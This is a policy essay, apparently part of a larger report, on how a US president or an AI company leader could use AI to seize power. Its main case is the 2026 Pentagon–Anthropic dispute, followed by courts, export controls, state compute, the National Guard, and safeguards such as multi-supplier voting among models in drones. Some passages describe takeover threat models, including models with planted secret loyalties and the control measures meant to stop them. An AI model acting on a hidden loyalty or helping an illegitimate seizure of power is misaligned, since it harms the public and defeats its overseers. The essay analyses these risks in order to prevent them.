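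On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and told him that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept, and Hegseth threatened it with two penalties that were hard to reconcile. The Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

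At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the supply-chain label and barred any company that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to *Judge*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026).

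### What the punishment threatened

Agencies obeyed at once. The personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and State Department staff received an internal instruction to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, many of them worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

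Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. If "multiple billions" means at least two, the punishment could have cost Anthropic twenty times as much as losing the agreement.

Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings could have done even more damage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent compute to Anthropic and sell to the military, so the ban, taken literally, would have forced them to choose between the two. Government lawyers later conceded that no law authorised it, but at the first hearing they refused to accept a court order against it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could have enforced the ban quietly by not renewing contracts with companies that ignored it.

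### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, and it filed both cases on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the label under the other law, and upheld it two to one on September 25.

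| Measure | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Told military contractors to cut all ties | Lin struck it down |
| Label under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems | Lin struck it down |
| Label under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Barred the military and its contractors from using Claude in military work | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

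Section 3252 dates from 2011. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified networks. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the supply-chain risk label is more typical for companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Lin held that the law was aimed at hidden attacks, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by arguing openly about a contract.

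Section 4713 comes from a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. It covers manipulation by any person, so the government doesn't have to show that the supplier is an adversary. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls the section rarely used. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the label in April, its judges wrote that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

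The judges also disagreed about what Claude could do. Lin found it undisputed that the limits on the military version existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and couldn't change it or shut it down. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit's majority gave more weight to the restrictions that Anthropic builds into its models. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, feared that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

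Lin compared officials' public and private writing to assess the government's motive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael's four-page memo justifying the label cited the company's hostility in the press. Michael wrote the memo while negotiating with Anthropic and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal label, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the military considered essential, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair hearing.

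Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

Under the two rulings, the military can exclude Anthropic, but the rest of the government can't carry out Trump's order. Even Lin didn't accept Anthropic's claim that the president lacked the power to give such an order. Anthropic won because of the government's motives and the procedure it followed. A more careful administration could have given neutral reasons, held a hearing and kept its insults private, which would have left Anthropic with a much weaker case.

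The D.C. Circuit's order in April suggests that courts may also be more cautious about restraining the government in wartime. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict. A head of state trying to take over an AI company would therefore have a better chance in court during a war, and heads of state have some control over when wars begin.

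### How far the military has replaced Claude

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. Lin's injunction three weeks later stopped the government from enforcing the measures in her case, but the label under the 2018 law stayed in force. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. Government lawyers, however, argued to Lin that Anthropic did not need further protection because its federal contracts had not yet ended and its valuation had risen. Lin replied that her injunction had caused both. Removal had evidently started, but it is unclear how much of Claude was left by the autumn.

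The military has had plenty of possible replacements for Claude, both on its classified networks and on its everyday platform, but they may not have taken over everything Claude did. Software built around one model needs testing and often some rewriting before it works with another. The Pentagon's six-month timetable suggests that it expected the change to be slow.

Other parts of the government moved closer to Anthropic. In April, company leaders met White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, and the NSA and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports cited by Lin. In early June, the Pentagon nevertheless reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026). A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed it again in September, despite comments by Commerce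 Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

Michael said in October that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon wasn't up for discussion, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

### Whether rivals made the refusal pointless

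One reading is that competition defeated Anthropic. Its refusal would have denied the Pentagon something only if other companies had refused too, and Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows that he knew they wouldn't. OpenAI and the Pentagon described safety measures in their own agreement, but Amodei called these "safety theater" in a message to his staff that The Information later published. He was hardly neutral, since he was writing about a competitor on the day he lost a customer. If he was right, though, the military soon had a supplier for the uses that Anthropic had refused.

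On this reading, having several companies helps a head of state, who can punish one that refuses to cooperate and buy from another. The other companies also learn that a competitor's refusal can bring them business.

The case can also be read more hopefully, because Anthropic survived. Lin's first injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued, before most of the threatened losses could happen. Employees of OpenAI and Google, including some from Google DeepMind, acted in their personal capacities to file a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Microsoft, retired military officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and a group of Catholic theologians also backed it in court. Trade associations, including TechNet (2026), argued that the government was using national security as a pretext in a quarrel over commercial terms.

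The competitors' employees couldn't stop their own companies from taking Anthropic's place, but they could give a judge expert evidence that the punishment would frighten others into silence. Lin cited a brief by 38 people from major AI companies on this point. The trade associations showed her that fear had spread well beyond one company. Customers were less dependable supporters, and some were already looking for ways to leave before the injunction.

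Anthropic's technical lead may have protected it as much as its allies did. After officials had labelled the company a threat, some still wanted its Mythos model badly enough to keep negotiating while others fought the company in court. A supplier with an average model would have had less to offer. The effect of a technical lead is therefore ambiguous, because it can help a company's leader seize power and also help the company refuse a president's demands.

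Both readings are partly right. Anthropic showed that an American AI company could refuse the government in 2026 and stay in business. But to stop a coup, a refusal would also have to keep the government from getting what it wants, and Anthropic didn't show that one company's refusal could do that.

### What the dispute didn't test

In the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, no one was trying to seize power. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and Anthropic's leaders accepted that the military makes military decisions. During a coup, a company would probably be refusing illegal orders, which would give it a better legal case and perhaps more allies. Its competitors might also hesitate more to take its place, since a sole ruler could later act against them.

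The government also mostly obeyed the courts. Lin noted that it had complied with her preliminary injunction for more than five months. A would-be sole ruler might ignore such an order, and a company could not enforce it. Even when everyone obeys, a court may be too slow. Twenty-seven days passed between Trump's order and the injunction, and most coups are over in far less time.

Anthropic never tried to cut the military off. It offered to keep supplying Claude under the existing limits or to help the military switch to another model. It couldn't have done much more, since it had no control over the models it had already delivered.

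This lack of control helped Anthropic in Lin's court, because a company that can't reach its model can't sabotage an operation. But the safeguards that would be most useful against a president also give the president the best legal reason to exclude their maker. If a company built in an emergency stop to prevent a coup, government lawyers could call it the kind of hidden weakness that the supply-chain laws are meant to remove, and the D.C. Circuit's majority was already worried about models that shut down unexpectedly. The lawyers could make the same argument about a model trained to refuse orders it judges unlawful.

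Government lawyers have made a broader version of this argument. At a hearing in July, they told Lin that AI models are so vast and opaque that the Pentagon can't inspect them the way it inspects ordinary hardware, Huamani reports. The government conceded that this is true of every company's models. If opacity and distrust together were enough to exclude a supplier, officials could exclude any AI company they came to distrust.

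### Forcing a company to supply

The most relevant part of the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use in February, lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work, and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Deliberately disobeying is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter an AI company, but the prison term might deter its executives.

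It is doubtful that the Act would have let Hegseth remove Anthropic's limits. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms, and that a Claude without them was a product it had never sold. The government could have replied that defence needs override a company's conditions. No court has settled the question, because Hegseth chose the label instead.

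The Act is also a poor basis for taking over a company. The original version let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A year earlier, President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He relied on his general powers as president, and the Supreme Court made him give the mills back because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure. A president who used the Act to close five companies' AI projects, as happens in *AI 2027*, would have to interpret it very broadly.

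A president could neutralize an AI company without owning it. The Act shields anyone who obeys a government order from damages for breaking other contracts. If the president told the owners of data centres to give defence work priority, they could move chips away from a disfavoured AI company, which could not sue them for the loss. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their compute, would be far more exposed than Google. The order would still need a connection to national defence, and controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market requires a finding that it is scarce and essential. That finding might be easy to make for AI chips. Congress has to renew most of the Act every few years, so legislators could narrow it then if they were still free to vote.

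### Export controls

Export controls have already stopped an American company from offering its best models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a new general rule. Anthropic then needed a licence before letting any foreign person, anywhere in the world, use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the use of such controls on AI models, and on access to them, as unprecedented.

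The letter formally applied only to foreigners. These included Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the company couldn't easily sort users by nationality, so it disabled the models, which it had launched only days before. Americans therefore lost access too, including some of the NSA analysts who used Mythos.

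According to Stan, Michael said the government had found that users could get around the safeguards of one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic refused to pull it back, and the government put the company under export controls within two hours. This is one side's account of a dispute, but Michael offered it as proof that the government would act. When asked, he said export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

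There may have been a real danger. A model with strong hacking abilities and broken safeguards is a good reason for urgent action, and a government that couldn't stop its release would also be unable to stop a reckless company leader. But the government could send the same letter for a bad reason, and a company resisting a president would find it hard to challenge in time. Congress exempted export controls from most of the ordinary rules for reviewing agency decisions. Anthropic won part of its case in San Francisco by showing that the Pentagon had acted arbitrarily. It normally couldn't use that argument against an export order, though it could still claim a violation of its constitutional rights.

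The controls also ended abruptly. On June 19, after meeting Amodei at a G7 summit, Trump said he no longer considered Anthropic a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*). On June 30 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the episode an 18-day standoff. When an official can switch off a company's main product and restore it within three weeks, the company's executives have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the president, whatever their contracts allow.

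Export controls on chips affect AI companies inside the country less directly. They limit what Nvidia and others may sell abroad, so they don't stop a company in California from buying chips for a data centre in Texas. But American companies that build data centres overseas may need licences for the hardware. The government can also demand concessions in exchange for licences. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from sales of certain chips to China in return for permission to export the chips. The constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids charging for licences. But a court can rule on such a deal only if someone with the right to sue does so, and neither company had much reason to.

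### Government shareholdings

By November 2026 the federal government held stakes in 40 companies. Even a small stake can affect a company's independence. In August 2025 Trump called for the resignation of the chief executive of Intel, the chip maker. About two weeks later, Intel agreed to sell the government nearly 10% of its shares for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants that Congress had already approved, and the chief executive kept his job.

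The Intel stake came with no seat on the board, and the government agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. The president has more power over U.S. Steel. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought it in 2025, the government received a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI company could let a president block the choice of a chief executive, or stop the company from moving its weights and data centres out of the government's reach.

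If the government seized such stakes, the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation, and it generally needs money from Congress to buy them. Both limits matter less when a company agrees, and companies may agree because they need grants, licences or contracts. An AI company facing an export order might decide that giving the government a golden share would harm it less than the order would. Shareholders could object, but they would have to weigh a future loss of independence against an immediate loss of revenue.

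### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The White House announced in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

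Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that breaks them doesn't automatically break a law. But the government can penalize companies that refuse to cooperate. Stan reports that a White House official had named export controls as a possible way to pressure companies before Michael endorsed the idea. The White House also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, with Michael as a vice chair responsible for relations with the companies and for how they report incidents. Anthropic agreed to rules overseen partly by the official who had written the memo against it.

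The accord could make a coup by a company leader harder. Auditors, like the evaluators already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, might notice preparations for one, and worried employees could take their concerns to an internal safety team. The accord does much less to prevent a coup by a president. Voluntary rules usually leave room for interpretation, and an administration that decides case by case who has complied can judge its critics more strictly than its friends. Binding law could be fairer if it set out what companies must do and let them appeal to a court.

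### Jack Ma and Ant Group

China shows what a government can do to a powerful technology company when courts do little to protect it. On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma, the country's best-known entrepreneur, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks behaved like pawnshops and that Chinese regulators were holding back innovation. He controlled Ant Group, which ran the payment service Alipay and was about to raise at least $34 billion in the largest share sale in history.

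Regulators summoned Ma on November 2. The next day, two days before trading was to begin, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale. Ma then stayed out of public view for almost three months. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, the online retailer he had co-founded, $2.8 billion for abusing its market power, and ordered Ant to reorganise under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6%.

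Regulators had reasons beyond his speech. Ant arranged a huge number of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. In Anthropic's case, the American government also had a plausible worry and was angry at public criticism. But it had to explain its reasons to judges, one of whom decided that they were a pretext, while Ant never challenged its regulators' reasons in court.

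The American government acted faster than the Chinese government. Anthropic lost its government customers a day after Amodei's statement, while Ant lost its share sale ten days after the speech. But Anthropic had a court order within a month, whereas Ant spent more than two years changing its business and ownership to satisfy the authorities. Amodei still runs Anthropic and still disagrees with officials in public.

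Ant also had a large, rich rival in Tencent, which owns China's other big payment service, but regulators soon fined and restricted Tencent too. When one authority can discipline every company in an industry, each has more to gain from keeping quiet than from defending a competitor. The state also gained influence over companies without buying them outright. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and received one of its three board seats.

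The Chinese government neutralized Ant's founder, Jack Ma, without destroying the business, and hundreds of millions of people still use its payment app, Alipay. In February 2025, two years after giving up control of Ant, Ma sat in the front row when President Xi Jinping met the country's leading entrepreneurs.

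## Whether regional governments and security agencies would be independent

A president can't dismiss an elected governor, so American states have a kind of independence that federal agencies lack, but the states have very little AI. The armed services and intelligence agencies use some of the best models in the country, but their heads answer to the president, who might be the person they need to stop.

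### What the states own

California is planning a public AI computer but has not built one. *CA SB53*, the California Legislature's 2025 law on frontier AI, set up a consortium to design a public cloud called CalCompute. The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027, and the State of California's official listing, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, shows none filed so far. Even after the report is filed, CalCompute can't go ahead until legislators fund it. California's colleges do share some AI hardware, with machines at more than 20 campuses in March 2026, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2026).

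New York has got further. In August 2026 its governor announced that Empire AI Beta was running at the University at Buffalo. The machine cost $40 million and is part of a $500 million state programme, UBNow (2026) reports. Empire AI, the consortium behind it, says it has 288 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If each does the work of three H100s, Beta equals 864 H100s, and OpenAI was using about 2,000 times as much compute at the end of 2025. The consortium also says Beta has 11 times the training capacity of its first machine, Alpha, which has 192 older chips according to RPI, a member university. By that measure, OpenAI had about 800 times as much compute as Beta.

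Beta is far too small to train a frontier model, but it could run an open-weight one. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Eight of Beta's chips hold about 1.5 terabytes, enough for one copy, so the whole machine could run 36 copies, each answering many people at once. A governor's lawyers and a state legislature could keep using those copies even if every AI company cut them off. Defending a whole state's networks against an opponent with a million chips would be much harder.

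Empire AI's *Who We Are* also mentions more than 300 research projects waiting to use the machine. The consortium's members are universities, which depend on federal grants. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $400 million in grants to one of them, Columbia, which then agreed to pay more than $220 million in a settlement that restored most of the money. A president who wanted Empire AI to turn away a governor's staff could start by threatening its members' grants.

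States could afford much more compute than they have. At the price New York paid, 1% of OpenAI's compute would cost about $790 million, which is about 0.25% of California's $321 billion budget for 2025–26. California would still have to buy its chips from Nvidia, and a president could try to use the Defense Production Act to make Nvidia supply other customers first.

### Who commands the National Guard

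A president can take over a state's National Guard even if the governor objects. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas, Orval Faubus, used the Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, although a federal court had ordered their admission. President Eisenhower took command of the entire Arkansas Guard, about 10,000 troops, and sent in army paratroopers. Members of the Guard were soon protecting the students. Eisenhower was enforcing the constitution against Faubus, so a regional government that uses its own troops to resist the national government can be in the wrong.

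Presidents have relied on the Insurrection Act, a group of old laws that let them use troops inside the country. In June 2025 Trump used a different law to take over 4,000 California National Guard troops and send them to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. That law requires an invasion, a rebellion, or a situation in which the president can't enforce federal law "with the regular forces". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected, but the troops went anyway. A district judge ruled for California within a week, but an appeals court let the deployment continue.

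Trump tried the same thing in Chicago that autumn and brought in Guard members from Texas, whose governor supported him. A judge blocked the deployment on October 9, and on December 23 the Supreme Court left that ruling in force by six votes to three, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025). The justices thought the law probably doesn't allow a president to use the Guard where he couldn't lawfully send active-duty soldiers. On October 23, 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the Los Angeles takeover had probably been illegal too. In *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* (2026), the law professor Ilya Somin welcomes the decision because the judges insisted on reviewing the president's claim of a rebellion and gave him only limited deference. He acknowledges that it has little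 immediate effect, since the troops had left months earlier.

California won its appeal 16 months after losing control of its soldiers, which would be much too late in a coup. Illinois did better because the judge in its case acted within days and the government obeyed. A president also has other ways to send troops. According to Just Security, a legal journal, the Supreme Court did not rule out using the Insurrection Act or sending active-duty forces under the president's own constitutional authority, though the Court's reasoning makes both harder to justify.

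About twenty states keep a separate defence force that the president can't call into federal service as a unit. These forces are small and mostly help after floods and fires.

### How far Washington has overridden state AI laws

State law could help expose a plot by a company leader. A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from AI they use internally. State officials therefore get some information about unreleased systems without relying on the federal government.

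By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws, but the Trump administration had tried to override them without one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a year of attempts, starting with an executive order that Trump signed in December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override any conflicting part of a state law like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

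Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had decided the dispute over it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the law, and the governor signed the replacement in May 2026. EPIC complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements. The cost and uncertainty of a lawsuit can evidently lead a state to give up a law, much as an AI company can lose customers before a judge rules.

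Congress could restrict states further. A House draft in June would have barred states from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill, would stop states from placing new obligations on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, which are the areas most useful for detecting a plot to seize power. Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, now wants to rewrite it so that stronger state laws survive, and her party takes control of the House in January.

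*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that states were passing more AI laws, though narrower ones than before. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Florida's Republican attorney general wants to stop OpenAI from developing its products until a court finds them safe (CBS News, *Can states try to regulate AI technology?*, 2026). Cases like these could slow a reckless company leader, but they would do much less against a president, because state laws on AI developers don't bind the federal government's own use of the technology.

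### Moscow in August 1991

A regional government can help defeat a coup even if it has almost no troops. On August 18, 1991, the head of the KGB (the Soviet security service) and other senior officials confined the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to his holiday home in Crimea. He was due to sign a treaty two days later that would have given the Soviet republics more power. The plotters formed an emergency committee, which included the defence and interior ministers, and sent tanks into Moscow on August 19.

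Russia was one of fifteen Soviet republics, and Boris Yeltsin had won its first presidential election two months earlier. KGB commandos were near his country house that morning, but nobody ordered them to arrest him. He drove to the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank and declared the committee illegal. Tens of thousands of people came to protect the building, and the crews of about ten tanks joined them. The telephones still worked, so Yeltsin's staff could call generals and spread his decrees. Officers who were supposed to storm the building on the second night did not attack. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. The next day the defence minister withdrew the troops, and the coup collapsed.

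Yeltsin had the authority of a recent election, but otherwise he depended on his opponents' mistakes and other people's choices. The plotters could have arrested him early and cut the telephone lines, but they couldn't easily have replaced the officers who didn't want to fire on a crowd. If obedient machines had driven the tanks, no crews would have changed sides, and the calls to generals would have mattered only if the generals could still stop the machines.

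Most of the other republics did little to oppose the coup. Several of their leaders waited to see who would win, and Azerbaijan's president seemed to welcome it. In Leningrad, though, the mayor talked the regional commander into keeping his troops out of the city. Two years later Yeltsin, by then president of independent Russia, dissolved its parliament, which the constitution didn't allow. When the members resisted, he ordered the army to shell the building he had defended during the coup, and after some hesitation its tanks did so.

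### Prussia in July 1932

In Germany, the much stronger regional government of Prussia gave up within a day. Prussia had about three fifths of the country's people and tens of thousands of police, while a treaty limited the national army to 100,000 soldiers. On July 20, 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen used an emergency decree to remove Prussia's ministers and put Berlin under military control. Prussia's interior minister, Carl Severing, said he would yield only to force, then left his office when the newly appointed police chief came with two officers.

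The ministers went to court. In October the judges ruled partly in their favour but left Papen in control of the police and the administration. When Hitler became chancellor the following January, Hermann Göring took over the Prussian police.

Prussia's government had lost its majority in an election that April and was serving as a caretaker. Its leaders doubted that their police would fight the army, and with about six million people out of work, they didn't expect a general strike to succeed. Yeltsin had far fewer armed men, but he had just won an election and could expect people to follow him. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, but they suggest that a state government with a fleet of police drones might still give in if its leaders thought they were alone.

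### Whose AI the agencies use

Until 2026 the Pentagon relied on one model, Claude, for its classified work. Emil Michael calls that a mistake, whatever one thinks of the dispute with Anthropic, because any single supplier might fall behind. He said that officers using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, now have ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for everyday work, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

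In June the cyber-defence agency CISA got full access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview but still lacked clear instructions from the White House, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that technology chiefs at other agencies had the same complaint. These agencies were waiting for the president's staff to tell them how to use a private company's product.

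Some of this AI runs on networks that its makers can't access, as the military's Claude did. But companies supply much of the hardware as well as the models. Since 2022 the Pentagon has bought cloud services, including classified ones, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under contracts worth up to $9 billion. In November 2026 the army offered developers long leases on land at nine bases for commercial data centres with their own power supplies (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). A commander could surround such a data centre with soldiers but would still need someone who knew how to run it.

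The agencies have access to good models but can't yet use them very well. One official told Vincent that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes with Claude at home, partly because GenAI.mil doesn't let users build agents. If that is typical, a private citizen with a subscription can do such work twelve times as fast as the Pentagon's staff.

The president can remove the head of any of these organisations. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of the navy, the director of the NSA and the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. An FBI director has a ten-year term, but the president can end it early, as Trump did in 2017. The Senate has to confirm most permanent successors, though an acting head can serve in the meantime. An agency head who refused an illegal order might therefore delay a coup only until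 the president found a deputy willing to obey it.

### Counting shared dependences

Agencies can look independent of one another when they aren't. Suppose three agencies use three different AI models, but two of the agencies rent computers from the same cloud company, and none may run AI without a current authorization from the interior ministry. An agency's AI stops if the agency loses its model, its cloud or its authorization, so the cloud company could stop the AI at two agencies and the ministry could stop it at all three.

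| Agency | Model | Cloud | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | A | North | Interior ministry |
| Border force | B | North | Interior ministry |
| Intelligence service | C | South | Interior ministry |

The independence of the three agencies can be measured by the smallest number of organizations that could stop them all by withdrawing support. It would take all three model makers or both cloud companies, but the ministry could do it alone, so the number is one. Although the agencies have different models, staff and leaders, they are no check on whoever controls the ministry.

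If the agencies no longer needed the ministry's permission, it would take two companies to disable all three, because North would have to cut off two agencies while South or the maker of model C cut off the third. Giving each agency its own cloud provider would raise the number to three, but this may reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose a plotter has an even chance of winning over each company, whatever the others decide. The chance of disabling all three agencies is then 47% with the shared cloud and 42% with separate clouds. It stays high because each agency still has two suppliers, and either one can shut it down.

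Relying on fewer suppliers helps more. If the agencies hold their models' weights, the makers can no longer cut them off, and the plotter's chance falls to 25% with the shared cloud and 12.5% with separate clouds. An agency that also had its own chips could run its AI from day to day without outside help, though the AI would slowly fall behind.

These figures assume that the companies decide independently. If one person can give orders to several suppliers, those suppliers count as one. Ordinary customers and some NSA analysts lost access to Anthropic's best models because of the export-control letter the company received in June. If officials could send similar letters to OpenAI and Google, having three suppliers would offer little protection against the president who commanded those officials.

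The American armed services already look a little like the example. Their staff can choose among Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, but they reach all three through GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon decides which models are secure enough for which kinds of data. The defence secretary could remove all three with one decision. For now, that would mainly slow planning and paperwork. Losing them would matter far more if the services came to depend on a shared platform to direct their weapons.

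### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought recommends that armed forces develop their AI with several independent projects instead of one. This is meant to make secret loyalties harder to plant, because one project's AI could check what another project's AI had designed. How well this works depends on how the armed forces combine the models.

If three companies' models each ran a third of an army's drones, one disloyal company would control a third of them, more than the tenth that Davidson thinks could be enough. The army would also have to trust three chief executives. It would do better to put all three models in every drone and let the drone attack only when at least two agreed. A single disloyal model could then neither launch an attack nor prevent one. Aircraft designers use this kind of voting to guard against faults. If each model worked 99% of the time and they failed independently,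 at least two would be working 99.97% of the time.

However, AI companies use similar methods and much of the same training data, so their models may make the same mistakes. The software that counts the models' votes would also become a target, because anyone who controlled it could ignore all three models. Commanders could become similarly dependent on Palantir's Maven if every model's output reached them through it.

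Buying from several AI companies would not remove the other dependencies they share. They all need advanced chips, which mostly come from Nvidia, they run on a small number of clouds, and the same officials approve them for secret work. The buyer can also ask every company for the same thing. The Pentagon wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), which drew on a freedom-of-information lawsuit. An army has ordinary reasons to want this, since a model that refuses to discuss weapons is of little use to it. But if three companies all supplied models that rarely refuse, the three would be no better at refusing to help with a coup than one.

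Forethought hopes that terms of service will be a durable safeguard because a government can't change them by itself. But a government with several suppliers can switch to another company instead, as the Anthropic dispute showed. Having several suppliers would therefore protect an army against a disloyal company leader better than it would protect the country against a president.

### Keeping one person from commanding enough

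Forethought's other rule is that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials in the ordinary hierarchy, or they could require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with judges able to veto them. Either arrangement would be a serious obstacle for a general acting alone. Nobody knows how much AI is "enough", though, since that depends on what the other forces do.

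The rule is weaker against someone who can dismiss the officials. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy also refused, and the third in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order the same evening. If each official independently had a 20% chance of obeying, a president who could go through ten of them would have an 89% chance of finding one who would. The refusals still mattered because they caused a public outcry and Nixon resigned ten months later, but a coup might not leave that much time for an outcry to have an effect.

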